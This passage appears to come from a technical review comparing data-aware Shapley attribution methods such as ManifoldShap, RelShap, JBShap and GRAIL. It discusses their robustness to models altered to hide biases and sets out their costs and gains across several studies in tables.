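| RelShap | 0% |

ManifoldShap removed about five sixths of the violations. This is probably the best available measure of how well an estimated region excludes impossible inputs, but it comes from a single small example. The figure also depends on how Lee and colleagues set up the region. In describing ManifoldShap, they mention a classifier, based for instance on kernel density estimation, but give no density threshold or mass level. A stricter threshold might have removed more violations but lowered accuracy further.

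The remaining 5% can still matter. At the highest setting, the addition for one of the life stages is 6, so if 5% of a coalition's retained completions break the rule and receive it, the coalition's worth rises by 0.3. That is large for a model whose ordinary outputs are 0 and 1. Restricted values are guaranteed to be unaffected only by the model's behaviour on inputs the classifier rejects. If the classifier accepts invalid inputs, their effect grows without limit as the model's outputs for them grow.

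Lee and colleagues also recorded which feature ranked first. Under Kernel SHAP, life stage ranked above age for more applicants as the addition grew. ManifoldShap and Conditional SHAP were less sensitive, but still ranked life stage first for what the paper calls a substantial fraction of applicants. RelShap always gave age the larger attribution. The paper shows the exact shares only in a chart.

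These rankings are hard to interpret because the two features should tie for many applicants. Suppose everyone with the life stage "older" is over 50, as in the paper's example. If a method removes every impossible completion, knowing that an applicant is "older" fixes the prediction at 1, just as knowing their age does. Both single-feature coalitions then have the same worth, so the features receive equal attributions. The same is true for "young" applicants, who are all under 50.

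For these applicants, small estimation errors decide which feature ranks first under ManifoldShap or Conditional SHAP. The number of wrong rankings is therefore a poor measure of how much credit the methods misplace. This also means that removing impossible completions cannot by itself explain why RelShap consistently ranks age first. That result must also depend on how RelShap fills in the age when only the life stage is known, or on how the count treats ties.

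Lee and colleagues ran two further checks, one with four features and another on two real datasets, German Credit and UW-CSE. Both avoid the problem of ties by measuring how far the attributions move as the addition grows. Attributions and rankings shifted under every method except RelShap, which did not change when it had the relevant rules. RelShap has an advantage in these tests, as ManifoldShap did in its own paper, because the rules that trigger the addition are the ones RelShap enforces. The tests are more informative about ManifoldShap, whose attributions moved even though it restricts the calculation to an estimated data region.

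### Weighting by density on census and image data

Yeh and colleagues tested their density-weighted values, JBShap, on two larger problems. JBShap has no cut-off, but it serves the same purpose as the restriction and has a similar trade-off.

The first problem uses US census data. A neural network was trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, after a bias related to sex was added. The network was then retrained to hide this bias in regions with little data, while keeping its predictions the same on more than 99% of test points. The average attribution of sex over 100 people was measured before and after retraining.

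The attribution to sex fell sharply and became negative under baseline Shapley values, which fill in missing features from a single reference input, and under interventional Shapley values. It fell by more than half under two versions of conditional Shapley values and only slightly under JBShap. The experiment compares each method with itself, so it measures how stable the attributions are but not how accurate they were initially.

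The conditional values dropped even though they are supposed to depend mainly on outputs near the data. Part of the drop may come from how Yeh and colleagues estimated them. One version used only 100 sampled completions per coalition, and if none of these lies near the data, the average depends entirely on outputs from sparse regions. The other version uses a surrogate model, and they altered the surrogate itself. An attacker could do this only by controlling the explanation software as well as the model.

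For the second problem, image classification, Yeh and colleagues ran a deletion test on 50 images, using a network that recognises 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored each method twice, by the model's output and by that output times the estimated density of the image. The table shows the area under the curve of the score as pixels are removed, where lower is better.

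| Method | Output times density | Output alone |
|---|---|---|
| JBShap | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional | 0.348 | 0.556 |

JBShap scored best on output times density, and baseline Shapley scored best on output alone, so each method did best on the quantity it divides among the pixels. Output alone is the relevant score for someone who wants to know which pixels drive the prediction, and by that score density weighting made the explanation about 9% worse. The test used only 50 images, so it is unclear whether such small differences would appear in a larger sample.

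JBShap scored highest on a third measure. Yeh and colleagues removed random sets of pixels and compared the drop in the function's value with the sum of those pixels' attributions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.182 for JBShap, 0.132 for baseline Shapley and 0.119 for conditional values. All three are low, perhaps partly because each explanation used only ten random orders of the pixels.

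The timings more clearly favour density methods. Training the classifier that estimates density took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for the surrogate model used to compute conditional values. ManifoldShap requires a similar classifier, so it would have the same advantage in training time. But each explanation still took about 1,800 seconds, even with one model run per coalition. Yeh and colleagues excluded methods that need more runs because they considered them infeasible at this scale. ManifoldShap needs more runs because it averages over many completions.

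Taufiq and colleagues also tested the earlier example $\exp(x_1^2/2)$, in which density weighting reverses the roles of the two features. ManifoldShap ranked the correct feature first at more than 98% of 500 points, while RJBShap did so at none of them.

### Generating plausible inputs

Researchers have also recently tried generating plausible inputs directly instead of discarding implausible ones. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for time series such as electrocardiograms. It divides a heartbeat into the segments that cardiologists use and treats properties of each segment, such as its height or width, as the features. When a property is missing from a coalition, the method draws a new value and generates a realistic segment to match.

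By default, Menadjiev and colleagues draw the missing properties from their marginal distribution and reject none of the draws. This avoids the selection bias that causes ManifoldShap to assign importance to unused features, but a heartbeat can still combine segments that rarely occur together, even if each one looks realistic.

Two tests scored the explanations by removing evidence from the signal. One replaced a segment with a realistic alternative, and the other replaced it with an unrealistic filler. The table compares the paper's method with one version of WindowSHAP, which computes Shapley values for fixed windows of time. Higher scores are better.

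| Data | Method | Realistic replacement | Unrealistic filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 |
| Synthetic signals | WindowSHAP | −0.298 | 0.548 |
| Heartbeats | GRAIL | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| Heartbeats | WindowSHAP | 0.625 | 0.506 |

Which of the two methods scores higher depends on the type of replacement, for real heartbeats as well as synthetic signals. The same is true on ImageNet, where each method scores higher on the test that resembles its own calculation. Reporting only one column of the results could therefore make either method look clearly better. Menadjiev and colleagues discuss ManifoldShap but did not include it, so their comparison does not test whether generating inputs is more accurate than discarding them.

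Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, also use a generative model, but for path-based attribution. The model chooses a path from a reference state to the input, and the method adds up each feature's effect along it. They found that one training technique made attributions more consistent between training runs, and that the method performed competitively against other path-based methods in deletion tests. Neither result measures the effect of keeping a Shapley calculation near the data.

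### Costs and gains by study

In the table, "not measured" means that the experiment had no comparison that could separate this effect from others.

| Study | Reference attribution | Region | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taufiq and colleagues, two features, correlation 0.85 | Interventional values of the original model | Estimated by a VAE, α = 0.999 | Ignored feature first for 4% of points instead of 0% | On the altered model, about 10% instead of over 50% |
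| Taufiq and colleagues, rising correlation | Interventional values | Density threshold, α ≈ 0.99 | Close to conditional values at a correlation of 0.99 | Not measured |
| Taufiq and colleagues, 100 to 500 features | Interventional values of the original model | Estimated by a VAE, α = 0.999 | Not measured | On the altered model, right feature first for over 80% of points instead of under 10% |
| Taufiq and colleagues, COMPAS and Communities and Crime | Interventional values of the original classifier | Classifier trained on perturbed data | Not measured | Made-up columns never rank first |
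| Lee and colleagues, age and life stage | Age should rank above life stage | Estimated region, with a separate rule for invalid inputs | Not measured | 5.1% of coalitions break the rule instead of 31.8% |
| Yeh and colleagues, census data | Each method's own values before the alteration | Density weighting, no cut-off | Not measured | Attribution of sex falls only slightly |
| Yeh and colleagues, ImageNet | None; deletion test, lower is better | Density weighting, no cut-off | 0.549 instead of 0.504 on output alone | 0.207 instead of 0.270 on output times density |
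| Menadjiev and colleagues, synthetic signals | None; removal test, higher is better | Generated segments, no cut-off | −0.184 instead of 0.548 with unrealistic filler | 0.872 instead of −0.298 with realistic replacement |
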